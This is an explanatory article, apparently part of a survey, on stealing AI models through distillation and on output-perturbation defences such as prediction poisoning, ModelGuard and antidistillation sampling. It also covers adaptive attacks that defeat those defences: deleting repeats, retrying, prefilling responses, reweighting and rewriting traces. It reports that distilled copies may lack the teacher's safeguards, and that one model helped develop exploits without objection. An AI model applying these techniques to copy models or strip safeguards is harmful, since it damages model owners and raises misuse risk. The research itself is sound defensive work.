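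Averaged over enough samples, the student's loss on text drawn at random from the teacher's distribution equals its loss on the teacher's full probabilities. The text is therefore a noisy version of those probabilities, and the student has to average out the noise over many similar passages. If the service always returns the most likely token, the alternatives never appear in the text.

Text has practical advantages over full probabilities. Comparing full probabilities requires the two models to share a vocabulary, or a way to translate between their vocabularies, while any model can train on any other model's text. People also publish chatbot conversations online, so an attacker may be able to collect text without querying the model.

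### The 2023 finding that copies learned style

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, built their main data set that way. They gathered about 50,000 conversations that users had shared on a website, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research collection, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on public chat servers. With this they fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples.)

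About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal or better. But on standard tests of exam questions from many subjects, factual questions about Wikipedia topics, and programming problems, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse. Training on more ChatGPT text didn't help, but starting from a larger model did.

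One example in the paper shows how the raters could have missed this. ChatGPT and the copy were both asked to compare two machine learning methods. Both gave an overview, listed the differences and ended with a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly right and the copy's was completely wrong. The raters were crowd workers with no particular expertise, and the researchers had removed coding questions from the comparison because the raters couldn't judge them reliably.

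The loss function may be part of the explanation. In a 100-token answer to a historical question, perhaps two tokens give the date and the other 98 are phrasing. A student can cut most of its loss by learning the phrasing, because it is similar across answers, while each date has to be learned separately. Gudibande and colleagues put more weight on how much more ChatGPT had learned than the student in pre-training. They thought it unreasonable to expect a fine-tuning set perhaps a thousand times smaller than the pre-training data to make up the difference.

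The study's results were less discouraging for a narrow task. The researchers had ChatGPT generate 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the Wikipedia test, and a student model trained on them improved greatly and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. The study therefore showed only that small models of 2023 could not acquire broad ability from a modest, mixed collection of chats, not that imitation fails in general. The researchers wrote that a better base model, or far more data, could close the gap.

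### Training on reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Suppose a student is learning to multiply 48 by 17. The answer alone, 816, doesn't show how to multiply 53 by 17. A trace might contain the steps 48 × 10 = 480, 48 × 7 = 336, and 480 + 336 = 816. The student can learn these predictable steps and use them on other numbers.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large reasoning model, along with six smaller models trained on R1's output. *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), an article in the newsletter TheSequence, describes the method. DeepSeek used R1 to generate around 800,000 responses, mostly long solutions that included false starts and corrections, and filtered them for correctness and readability. It then fine-tuned four Qwen models, of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two Llama models,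 of 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek did not train these six models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for the attempts that succeed.

DeepSeek's technical report gives scores on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. R1 scored 79.8%, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student 72.6% and the smallest student 28.9%. DeepSeek also applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, without R1's solutions, and that version scored 47.0%. DeepSeek made these measurements itself, but it released the students' weights, so others can test those models.

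DeepSeek owned the teacher, so this was not theft. The result is still relevant to extraction because the students learned only from the teacher's text, which an attacker could also collect if the traces were visible.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The two experiments differ in nearly every respect:

| | Gudibande and colleagues | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Students | GPT-2 and LLaMA, 1.5 to 13 billion parameters | Qwen and Llama, 1.5 to 70 billion parameters |
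| Training text | Public chats with ChatGPT, up to 150 million tokens | About 800,000 responses, largely reasoning traces |
| Filtering | Removed duplicates and other languages | Kept correct and readable solutions |
| Where students were weak or strong | Weak on general knowledge and programming | Strong on competition mathematics |

Better base models probably explain much of the change. Gudibande and colleagues found that improving the base model helped when adding data did not. The smallest students in both experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, so size can't be the whole explanation, but Qwen was much newer and had far more pre-training. A student that already has the necessary facts and skills only needs to learn how to use them at length.

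Narrower tasks would also help, as the Wikipedia experiment suggested. Competition mathematics relies on a limited set of methods, and a student doesn't need to memorise thousands of unrelated facts.

The effect of filtering is harder to judge. If the teacher solves 70% of the problems, a student trained on its unfiltered output sees 300 wrong solutions in every thousand. Checking the solutions against known answers removes all or nearly all of the wrong ones, but these two experiments don't show how much worse the students would have done without that check.

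The amount of text also changed, which is easy to overlook when papers count examples rather than tokens. If DeepSeek's responses averaged 2,000 tokens, the set contained 1.6 billion tokens, about ten times the largest amount used in 2023.

Some evidence suggests that training on answers without reasoning traces can harm a student model that already reasons. In *Preserving the trace*, Li and Debnath (2026) fine-tuned reasoning models from three families on such data and report that the models' reasoning fell to zero. The result comes from a blog run by Crusoe, a company that sells AI computing, so it needs independent confirmation. To measure what traces add, a researcher has to keep the student and tasks the same and change only whether the student gets the traces.

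### OpenAI's experiment with exact traces

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes the design of a similar experiment that OpenAI ran. OpenAI shows customers a summary of a model's reasoning but hides the exact trace, and it wanted to know how much the hidden trace would help someone train a copy.

The teacher, a model of the same class as OpenAI's then-flagship GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI started every training run from the same pre-trained student. One version learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries, and tool-use records that a customer would normally get. Another learned from the exact traces. Both then had a light round of reinforcement learning.

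OpenAI tested the students before and after that round on two cybersecurity benchmarks, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. It also varied the inference budget, the amount of text a student could generate while working on a task. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), gives these scores from OpenAI's chart:

| Benchmark | Stage | Inference budget (weighted tokens) | Student given summaries | Student given exact traces |
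|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | about 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | about 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | about 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | about 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

With the largest budget, the student given exact traces outscored the student given summaries after reinforcement learning, by 9.8 points on ExploitBench and 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro. With the small budget, the student given summaries led by 4.4 points on ExploitBench. A Spanish report, OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, says that the student given exact traces stayed ahead after reinforcement learning only at the largest budget tested. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*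 says less precisely that the advantage persisted at "higher" budgets.

Length is a likely reason for the reversal. A student trained on exact traces learns to write long ones, so it may reach a tight output limit before it finishes, while a student trained on summaries learns to write shorter ones. If this is right, the exact traces taught a method that helps only when the limit is high enough for the student to finish.

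OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces can limit how much cyber ability a copy acquires. The results support this for one student and one training method, at a high budget. In these results, reinforcement learning made a larger difference than the traces did. On SEC-bench Pro, it raised the score of the student given summaries from 1.5% to 30.6%, a gain nearly four times the advantage that exact traces still gave afterwards.

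There are several reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. OpenAI designed, ran and reported the study itself, and it has a commercial interest in keeping traces hidden. It says it will test other students and training procedures. ExploitBench covers 41 vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, so a difference of 9.8 points amounts to about four complete exploits. David Brumley of Bugcrowd, the security company that launched the benchmark with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, warned against extrapolating from it. He said a model might perform differently on a vulnerability in a web application, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits*.

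The two students may also differ in how much training they get. An exact trace is longer than its summary, so a student trained on exact traces would train on more text for the same number of tasks. To separate the effect of the traces' content from that of their length, OpenAI would need to train both students on the same number of tokens or for the same computing time.

### Whether a summary is enough

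OpenAI's results suggest that summaries contain much of the useful information, at least once the student has had some reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) report in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that data readily available from current services improved a student's reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. They expect any defence to fail if it still reveals enough to reconstruct a rough version of the trace.

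This doesn't fully agree with OpenAI's finding that exact traces kept an advantage at the largest budget. But the two studies measured different abilities, and a trace might matter more for a long attempt at a software exploit than for a shorter reasoning problem. Both studies suggest that testing a copy straight after distillation can mislead. On SEC-bench Pro, the student given exact traces scored almost nine times as high as the other student before reinforcement learning, but only about a quarter higher afterwards.

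Reinforcement learning could close the gap because a student doesn't need every step if it can supply the missing ones. In the multiplication example, a summary might read "split 17 into 10 and 7, then add the two products". This is enough only for a student that can already multiply by 7, and practice on problems with known answers will teach that student to carry out the steps reliably. If this explanation is right, summaries will protect less as freely available base models improve. Companies have other ways to guard their traces, and some researchers have tried altering the text so that models trained on it perform worse, but a student that can fill in missing steps is a problem for both approaches.

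Scores taken right after fine-tuning can also be too low if the student has abilities that the test doesn't reveal. The forum post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* examines why a student sometimes gets worse when it trains on another model's text. One experiment mixed two kinds of training data, labelled mode A and mode B, and the student then did worse only when its instructions named mode B. The post concludes that the student had learned bad habits tied to that context, while its general ability survived. A later round of training might then recover ability that an early test would have counted as lost.

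### Would the student have improved anyway?

It is hard to say how much of a student model's ability came from its teacher. Some may have come from pre-training, as with image classifiers, and modern students also improve through further training that might have worked without the teacher's text.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese and other developers can make faster and larger gains by using American models' responses at each stage of training. That claim depends on what these developers would have achieved without those responses. Proof that a company collected millions of responses would show that it could have learned from them, but not how much it did. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is more cautious about the size of the effect. It says that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer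 can get and how much computing power is available for training.

A direct test would train the same student, with the same computing power, in three ways. One copy would learn from the target's responses, another from a different teacher's responses to the same prompts, and a third from no teacher at all. The third would still need something to train on, such as solutions written by people, or its own attempts after a filter has removed the wrong ones. Suppose the results were as follows:

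| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None of this training | 40% |
| Same computing power, no teacher | 55% |
| Responses from a different teacher | 66% |
| Responses from the target | 70% |

Only 4 of the 30 points gained depended on the target in particular. Extra training alone would have produced 15, and any capable teacher would have added another 11. Comparing only the first and last rows would wrongly credit the target with all 30. An owner claiming damages would care about the 4 points, while a government worried about how fast a competitor can catch up might care about the 15 that required a teacher of some kind (the 11 plus the 4).

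All the copies would need the same reinforcement learning afterwards, since it can shrink or widen the differences between them. The researcher should also repeat each run to see how much the scores vary by chance. The student with no teacher is an imperfect baseline, because people have posted so much chatbot text online that a student pre-trained on recent web pages has probably learned from several teachers already. A different teacher's text could also leave the student worse off than having no teacher, if it caused the kind of damage described in the forum post.

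DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model roughly covers two of the three conditions. The student trained on R1's text scored 25.6 points higher than the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, which is good evidence that the text helped. But DeepSeek didn't match the computing power, and text from a different reasoning model might have worked just as well. OpenAI's experiment is narrower because both students learned from the same teacher, so the difference between them measures only what exact traces add to a summary.

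### Can a student outgrow its teacher?

In practice, an attacker can discard the teacher's mistakes and train a student that outperforms it. Without this filtering, a student that minimised the distillation loss perfectly would give every token the same probability as the teacher, mistakes included, so it would perform no better.

Suppose the attacker has 1,000 problems with known answers. The teacher solves each of the first 500 nine times out of ten, each of the next 300 three times out of ten, and the last 200 never. With one attempt at each problem, it would solve about 540. By asking for eight attempts at each and keeping any correct solution, the attacker would collect solutions to nearly all of the first 500 and about 283 of the next 300. A student that learned all these solutions would solve about 783 of the problems. It wouldn't necessarily do as well on new ones, but it would have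 learned from better solutions than the teacher produces on average.

The extra information comes from the answer key. When there is no way to check answers, as with much writing and advice, the attacker can't filter as easily. Filtering also adds nothing on the 200 problems the teacher never solves, where the student would need reinforcement learning, better data or another teacher. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* cites work by Xu and colleagues in which students surpassed their teachers.

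Many students will hit their own limits before they match the teacher. DeepSeek's smallest student had the same teacher and data as its 32-billion-parameter student, but it scored 28.9% on the mathematics competition, while the larger one scored 72.6%. On ExploitBench, the best student in OpenAI's study scored 36.0%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% in a separate test by the British and American governments' AI institutes, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The comparison is rough because the settings may differ, but exact traces don't appear to have brought the student close to the best models.

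Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2% on the same government test, and The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may explain why it was so far behind. A model that relied on copying might well lag behind its teachers, but so might one whose developer had less computing power or had put less effort into cybersecurity, and a benchmark score isn't enough to identify the cause.

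### Whether refusals and other safeguards carry over

Distillation trains the student to predict refusals just like any other text in the teacher's responses, so the student can learn to refuse similar requests. Without refusals in those responses, it learns nothing about refusing from the teacher. An attacker who wants the teacher's abilities has little reason to collect refusals, and keeping only correct solutions would remove them anyway. Distillation doesn't copy the owner's external filters, whether or not the responses include refusals.

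The Frontier Model Forum warns that copying a model's abilities without its safety measures raises the risk of misuse. In OpenAI's study, the teacher was doing programming and defensive work that it had no reason to refuse, yet its traces improved the student's scores on a test of exploiting software. Training the teacher to refuse dangerous requests wouldn't have prevented this. However, both benchmarks measure ability, so the scores don't show whether either student would have refused a harmful request.

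Evidence from released models is hard to interpret. The government institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits, and that it helped without objection. That would be a concern wherever its abilities came from, but it doesn't show that distillation removed the safeguards, because a developer decides how much refusal training to give its own model.

The three-way experiment could also settle this if the researcher sent each student a set of harmful requests and counted the refusals. The researcher would need to test each student before training as well, since it may already refuse some of the requests. A student that refused 80% of them at the start and 30% after distillation would have lost safeguards it already had, which is a different problem from failing to acquire the teacher's. If the refusal rate fell just as far in the student trained without a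 teacher, the cause would be the extra training rather than the copying.

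## Whether altered outputs can stop copying

If a model's answers are enough to train a copy, its owner can try altering them before the service returns them. Any defence that works this way is called *output perturbation*. The owner wants the changes to harm a copy as much as possible and honest customers as little as possible.

### What honest customers lose

The simplest ways to alter outputs are to round the probabilities or return only the top class. Some services return only the few largest probabilities. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, point out that OpenAI's service returned only 2% of the available information and AI21 Studio's only 0.03%. All these measures withhold information from customers who need to know how uncertain the model is. More elaborate defences return a full set of probabilities, but with false values.

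Suppose a classifier for photographs of skin gives probabilities of 0.6 for a harmless mole, 0.3 for a benign growth and 0.1 for melanoma, and its owner changes these to 0.45, 0.15 and 0.4. The mole is still the top class, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. A substitute trained on the altered probabilities learns to give the picture too high a probability of melanoma, but an attacker who keeps only the top class is unaffected. A clinic that orders a biopsy whenever the probability of melanoma exceeds 0.2 now orders one it doesn't need.

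An attacker can always ignore the probabilities, so a defence that never changes the top class can't protect a model better than returning hard labels would. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) makes this criticism of an earlier defence that adds deceptive noise but keeps the top class. Changing the top class would mislead this attacker, but it would also give customers wrong answers.

Researchers therefore measure the harm to customers by the number of extra classification errors and by the total change to the probabilities, called the ℓ1 distance. This distance is 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.60 in the example and cannot exceed 2.

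### Choosing the most damaging change

Orekondy and colleagues, who devised Knockoff Nets, introduced a defence called *prediction poisoning* in 2020. It chooses the altered answer that most changes what a substitute learns from it. When a substitute trains on one answer, its weights move in the direction

y₁g₁ + y₂g₂ + … + y_K g_K

Here y_k is the probability of class *k*, and g_k is the direction that would make the substitute more likely to choose that class. Prediction poisoning replaces y with an altered answer ỹ:

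choose ỹ to maximise the angle between Σ y_k g_k and Σ ỹ_k g_k

subject to Σ |ỹ_k − y_k| ≤ ε

The limit ε is the largest distance the owner will accept, and ỹ must still be a valid set of probabilities.

The skin example shows the effect if we look only at the substitute's three logits. Suppose the substitute currently gives each class a probability of one third. The clean answer pushes the logits by 0.27, −0.03 and −0.23, while the altered one pushes them by 0.12, −0.18 and 0.07. These two directions are about 74 degrees apart, and the altered answer raises the melanoma logit instead of lowering it.

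The owner doesn't know the attacker's network, so the calculation uses a stand-in, called a surrogate. The calculation also requires a separate gradient for every class, which Mazeika and colleagues say takes an immense amount of computation when there are many classes.

Kariyappa and Qureshi's *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) proposes a defence that takes much less computation. Many attackers query with pictures unlike the target's training data, so a detector scores how unusual each input is. Ordinary inputs get the target's real answer. As inputs become more unusual, the service shifts towards the answer of a second network trained to give the correct class a low probability. This protects the model only if the attacker lacks pictures similar to the training data. Honest customers who submit unusual photographs also get misinformation.

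Mazeika and colleagues compared the two defences on several classifiers. Their attacker used Knockoff Nets without adaptive choice of queries. The table shows the copy's error rate on CIFAR-10 under set limits on how much each defence could harm customers.

| Harm allowed | Random changes | Adaptive misinformation | Prediction poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 extra point of error | 9.8% | 10.4% | 12.6% |
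| 5 extra points of error | 10.6% | 16.3% | 22.6% |
| Distance of 0.1 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 8.7% |
| Distance of 0.5 | 9.3% | 12.1% | 9.5% |

At a distance of 0.5, almost as large as the change in the skin example, prediction poisoning did little more damage than random changes. It became effective when the owner accepted five extra errors in every hundred answers, though the copy was still right more than three-quarters of the time. The ranking of the defenses also depended on the task. On a classifier for 200 bird species, with two extra percentage points of error allowed, adaptive misinformation raised the copy's error to 58.6% and prediction poisoning raised it to 52.3%.

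Stronger settings quickly reduce the accuracy customers get. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) tested its label-only attack against both defences on CIFAR-10. Adaptive misinformation reduced the target's accuracy from 91.56% to 91.23% at its weakest setting and 85.14% at its strongest. Prediction poisoning left accuracy unchanged at one setting and reduced it to 89.45% at another.

Mazeika and colleagues' own defence, *gradient redirection*, pushes the substitute's weights in a direction *z* that the owner chooses:

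choose ỹ to maximise Σ ỹ_k (g_k · z)

The limits on ỹ are the same as before. Each class now has a value, g_k · z, and the best alteration moves as much probability as the limit allows from the classes with the lowest values to the class with the highest. In the skin example, suppose melanoma has the highest value and the benign growth the lowest. With a distance limit of 0.60, the owner can move 0.3 from the benign growth to melanoma and return 0.6, 0 and 0.4. Mazeika and colleagues prove that no other answer within the limit pushes the surrogate further towards z. Calculating the values takes about as much work as three extra runs of the network, however many classes there are. Their full defence, GRAD², caused more errors in the copy than the best earlier methods at most of the limits they tested. The proof applies to the surrogate, though, and an attacker's network may respond differently.

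Which defence looks best also depends on how researchers measure the harm. Reverse Sigmoid, an older defence, does well if they count only classification errors, but Mazeika and colleagues consider it unusable because it does so by distorting the probabilities far too much.

### Recovering the clean answers

These defences work best against an attacker who trains on whatever the service returns. An adaptive attacker, who knows which defence is in place, can try to undo the changes before training. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023) developed an extraction attack to get through such defences in *D-DAE*. A later journal paper, *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses*, has the same aim.

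*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker who knows the defence can try to undo it. The attacker applies the defence to clean answers, which gives pairs of answers before and after the change, and trains a neural network on these pairs to estimate the clean answer from the altered one. The attacker then trains the substitute on the estimates. The paper reports that such attacks can significantly weaken earlier perturbation defences.

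They also describe the best possible recovery, which they call the Bayes attack. The attacker builds a table of possible clean answers and what the defence turns each of them into, looks up the answer the service returned, and averages all the clean answers that could have produced it. Suppose only two clean answers lead to 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40. One is the true answer of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their average of 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15 is a distance of only 0.10 from the true answer, compared with 0.60 for the altered one. The full table would be impossibly large, so Tang and colleagues used a smaller version that samples answers close to the true one. This is a demanding test of a defence because the sampling requires knowing the true answer, which gives the attacker extra help.

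An attacker can remove random noise even more easily, by sending the same input many times and averaging the answers. Tang and colleagues therefore consider only defences that always alter a given answer in the same way.

ModelGuard tries to make the table useless. It keeps the top class and limits the distance, and it comes in two versions. The simpler one assumes that the attacker doesn't recover the clean answers well and picks the most damaging alteration by linear programming. The stronger one, ModelGuard-S, tries to leave the attacker as uncertain as possible about the clean answers. It relies on a lower bound that holds for any recovery method:

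expected squared error ≥ (n / 2πe) × e^(2h/n)

Here *n* is the total number of probabilities returned, and *h* is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the clean answers once the attacker has seen the altered ones. When the clean answers behind one altered answer vary more widely, the attacker learns less from their average.

Tang and colleagues report that ModelGuard protects significantly better against adaptive attacks than earlier defences, with less harm to customers. Adaptive attacks are the right ones to test against, and the lower bound is an advance on defences that only beat a particular attack. But ModelGuard never changes the top class, so it has no effect on an attacker who uses only hard labels. Its benefit over returning only labels is that customers still get approximate probabilities.

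### Antidistillation sampling

A language model's owner has more room to alter an answer, because many different texts can lead to the same result. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) change which tokens the model picks so that the reasoning trace still reaches the right answer, but a student model trained on it learns poorly. As with classifiers, the owner doesn't know the attacker's model, so they use a small proxy model in its place.

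The method gives each possible next token *v* a harm score, Δ(v), and samples from an adjusted distribution:

probability of v ∝ exp( ln p_T(v) / τ + λ Δ(v) )

Here p_T(v) is the teacher's normal probability for token v, τ is the temperature (higher values make the choice more random), and λ sets the strength of the defence. If λ is zero, the teacher generates text normally.

In principle, the owner could find the harm score by training the proxy on each token in turn and checking whether it got worse at a set of maths problems. That would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues instead work out once, in advance, which small change to the proxy's weights would make it worse at the problems. They keep two versions of the proxy, one with its normal weights and one with the harmful change, and compare them:

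Δ(v) = [ ln p_harmed(v) − ln p_normal(v) ] / ε

where ε is the size of the change. A token that the harmed proxy makes more likely than the normal one is a token that would push a student in the harmful direction. (Both ways of calculating the score give the same inner product of two gradients when the change is small enough.) Running the two versions once gives scores for the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the temperature is 1, and the values of λΔ are −0.5 and 0.5. The adjusted probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64, so the teacher now usually picks the token that was originally less likely. One such substitution may be harmless, but a long trace contains hundreds of them.

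The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The proxy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the student was a Llama model of the same size, so the defence had to work on a student with a different architecture from the proxy's. Savani and colleagues tested them on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and on the harder MATH set. Their baseline was to raise the teacher's sampling temperature, which also spoils the traces. Antidistillation sampling made the student worse than it was without distillation while the teacher's accuracy was still 70%, whereas the baseline had to reduce the teacher's accuracy to 20% to do the same.

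That is a much better tradeoff than the baseline offers, but the teacher still loses a lot of accuracy. Other researchers later measured the same teacher at about 87% on GSM8K without a defence, so the defence would give customers more than twice as many wrong answers.

The teacher's accuracy also understates the damage to its traces, because a trace can contain nonsense and still end with the correct answer. In one of Savani and colleagues' examples, with the teacher at 70.8% accuracy, the trace for a problem about selling paintings opens with a string of unrelated words and a statement that the model isn't designed to help with sales calculations, followed by a correct solution. At milder settings, the traces look nearly normal, with an occasional stray word.

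### Making the changes harder to notice

Several later defences try to keep the trace readable. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling sometimes switches language mid-trace or produces meaningless fragments, even when the final answer is right. Its proposed method adjusts the teacher's token scores differently and produces cleaner text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses research on which sentences in a trace matter most to the result, and considers how easily someone could detect the poisoning.

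Other defenses leave the model unchanged and edit its reasoning trace afterwards. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites traces and checks, partly through human evaluation, that they keep their information. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) also rewrites traces. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) complicates the trace's presentation after the model has answered, to distract a student model from the underlying reasoning. *ADS-C* (2026) extends antidistillation sampling to classifiers by applying it to their soft labels.

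An attacker's obvious response to altered text is to rewrite it. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), which alters the style of traces, tested this with a paraphrasing tool called DIPPER. Students trained on the paraphrased traces still did badly. But DIPPER replaces words and reorders sentences, which leaves much of a trace's structure in place. A modern language model could rewrite the whole trace, so the paper uses a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to simulate a stronger attacker.

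### How much a better attacker recovers

Three 2026 studies tested antidistillation sampling against attackers who do more than train on the unmodified traces. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) used the same models and the same 5,231 GSM8K problems as Savani and colleagues, and considered only settings where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy.

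The altered traces often contain repeated passages, and deleting these before training raised the student's accuracy well above the published figures. This made the traces worth using at every setting tested, including those where the original experiment had found them worse than no distillation. The attacker needed no extra queries and didn't have to know how the defence worked.

Libon and colleagues then let the attacker ask again when the teacher got a problem wrong. With twice as many queries as problems, the student almost fully recovered at the three mildest of the five settings. They argue that this is fair because honest customers of a less accurate service would also have to ask again. If each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, a customer needs about 1.4 attempts on average to get a correct answer. A stronger defence makes customers retry more, so it is also fair to allow the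 attacker more queries.

Some services also let the customer write the beginning of the model's response. Starting the response with a single ordinary word raised the student's accuracy by about five more points, and with larger query budgets the accuracy recovered almost completely at all five settings. Once the trace starts sensibly, the rest is much less noisy.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, gave the attacker no extra queries at all. Their adaptive student estimates how much each trace would improve its score on a set of test problems and gives the more useful traces more weight in training:

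weight of a trace ∝ e^(η × estimated value)

If η is zero, every trace counts equally, and larger values concentrate training on the best ones. Allouah and colleagues also tested a defence of their own, called Product-of-Experts, which mixes the teacher with a weaker proxy:

probability of v ∝ p_T(v)^(1−γ) × p_P(v)^γ

This reduces the probability of tokens that the teacher rates much more highly than the proxy does, since these probably contain what a student has yet to learn. For example, if the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9, the proxy gives it 0.5, there is only one alternative and γ is 0.65, the mixture gives it 0.68. The results on GSM8K were:

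| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student, traces weighted equally | Student, better traces weighted more | Time to generate traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the accuracy of the owner's model by 5 points, and lowered the copy's by 23 points with the simpler student but only 5 with the adaptive one. On MATH, both defences reduced the student's accuracy from 15% to 9% when it weighted the traces equally, and to 13% when it adapted. Product-of-Experts also produced more traces that a reader could check step by step, according to a language model's ratings. Those ratings agreed fairly well with a person's ratings of 30 traces.

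Javaheri and colleagues tested whether antidistillation sampling still works when the attacker follows distillation with reinforcement learning. They used three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. All three harmed a student with half a billion parameters immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the students trained at the two lower strengths almost caught up with one trained on clean traces. They also outperformed a student trained only with reinforcement learning, so the poisoned traces had still helped them. The harm lasted only at the highest strength, which made the teacher itself nearly useless.

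All three studies used small models and mathematics problems with known answers. Without known answers, attackers would find it harder to remove the effects of the defence, but customers would also find it harder to notice when they got a worse answer.

### Is the trade unavoidable?

Javaheri and colleagues argue that altering individual responses probably can't prevent distillation at all. They give the example of a proof. A researcher may want one for a paper and an attacker may want one to train a model, and leaving out steps would harm both. The general argument has two premises:

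1. An answer that is useful to a client is also useful as training data.
2. The provider can't tell clients and attackers apart, so it has to give both the same answer.

If both are true, the provider can't spoil the answers for attackers without making them worse for clients.

The usefulness premise is too simple, because the same answer can be more useful to a client than to a student. In the earlier multiplication example, the bare answer is enough for a client but teaches a student very little. Antidistillation sampling can also make a trace much less useful to a student while lowering the teacher's accuracy only slightly. This is possible because the student learns to predict the exact tokens, while a person reads for the meaning.

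But an attacker doesn't have to train on the exact tokens. If a client can understand the text, a capable language model can probably rewrite it into better training data. Javaheri and colleagues note that rephrasing text often removes subtle patterns in it. A weaker version of the premise is therefore more convincing, namely that an attacker can, with some extra work, turn an answer that is useful to a client into useful training data.

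Work on learning from noisy answers supports this for simple models. Chandrasekaran and colleagues, in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018), compare extraction to active learning, where a learner chooses its questions. Active learning has methods for finding a straight decision boundary, like the one in the logistic regression example, from answers that are sometimes wrong. Suppose a service gives a random 20% of its yes-or-no answers incorrectly. A client who asks once has a 20% chance of getting the wrong answer, but an attacker who asks nine times and takes the majority answer has only about a 2% chance. If the service always repeats the same wrong answer for the same input, the attacker can query other inputs instead, because a single straight line has to fit most of the answers.

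This is a good reason to think that random noise harms clients more than attackers. But it may not apply to the defences described here, which choose changes to mislead a student model and protect networks with far more complicated decision boundaries. *Model Privacy* (2025) analyses the trade-off for four kinds of learning method, from nearest neighbours to neural networks, and looks for cases where attacks are easier to defend against. A proof covering every attacker and every useful answer would have to deal with all such cases.

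*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that much of the success reported for extraction comes from data the attacker already has, rather than from the target's answers. If so, a defence that alters those answers might appear to fail because the copy stays accurate, even though much of that accuracy never depended on them.

The premise that the provider can't tell users apart is plausible for a single query. Adaptive misinformation tries to identify attackers by treating unusual inputs as suspicious, but an attacker with ordinary bird photographs sends the same kind of input as an honest birdwatcher. A long series of queries may reveal more. A provider can also refuse all queries on a subject, from any user, which Javaheri and colleagues consider sensible for areas such as cybersecurity, where the risk of copying may outweigh the loss to customers.

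Even if both premises were true, the harm to clients and attackers wouldn't have to be equal. An owner might accept one more wrong answer in every hundred if it made copying ten times as expensive. The best current evidence, from Allouah and colleagues, suggests that the harms are much closer to equal, and their attacker only reweighted the traces. Combining reweighting with retries, rewriting and reinforcement learning would probably help the attacker further, though none of the three studies tested them all together.

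### What a fair test would require

Libon and colleagues propose that every evaluation should state the attacker's query budget, how many different prompts the attacker has, and what the service's interface allows. Most studies of language-model defences assume that the attacker sends each prompt once, so the query budget equals the number of prompts. Real attackers may have few good prompts but plenty of money for repeated queries, or the reverse.

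The attacker should also know how the defence works and be free to process the answers in any way. For a classifier, this includes discarding the probabilities or trying to recover the clean ones. For a language model, it includes deleting repetitions, having a strong model rewrite the traces, and giving the better ones more weight. All of this happens on the attacker's own computers, so the provider can't prevent it. The test should include any later training a serious attacker would do.

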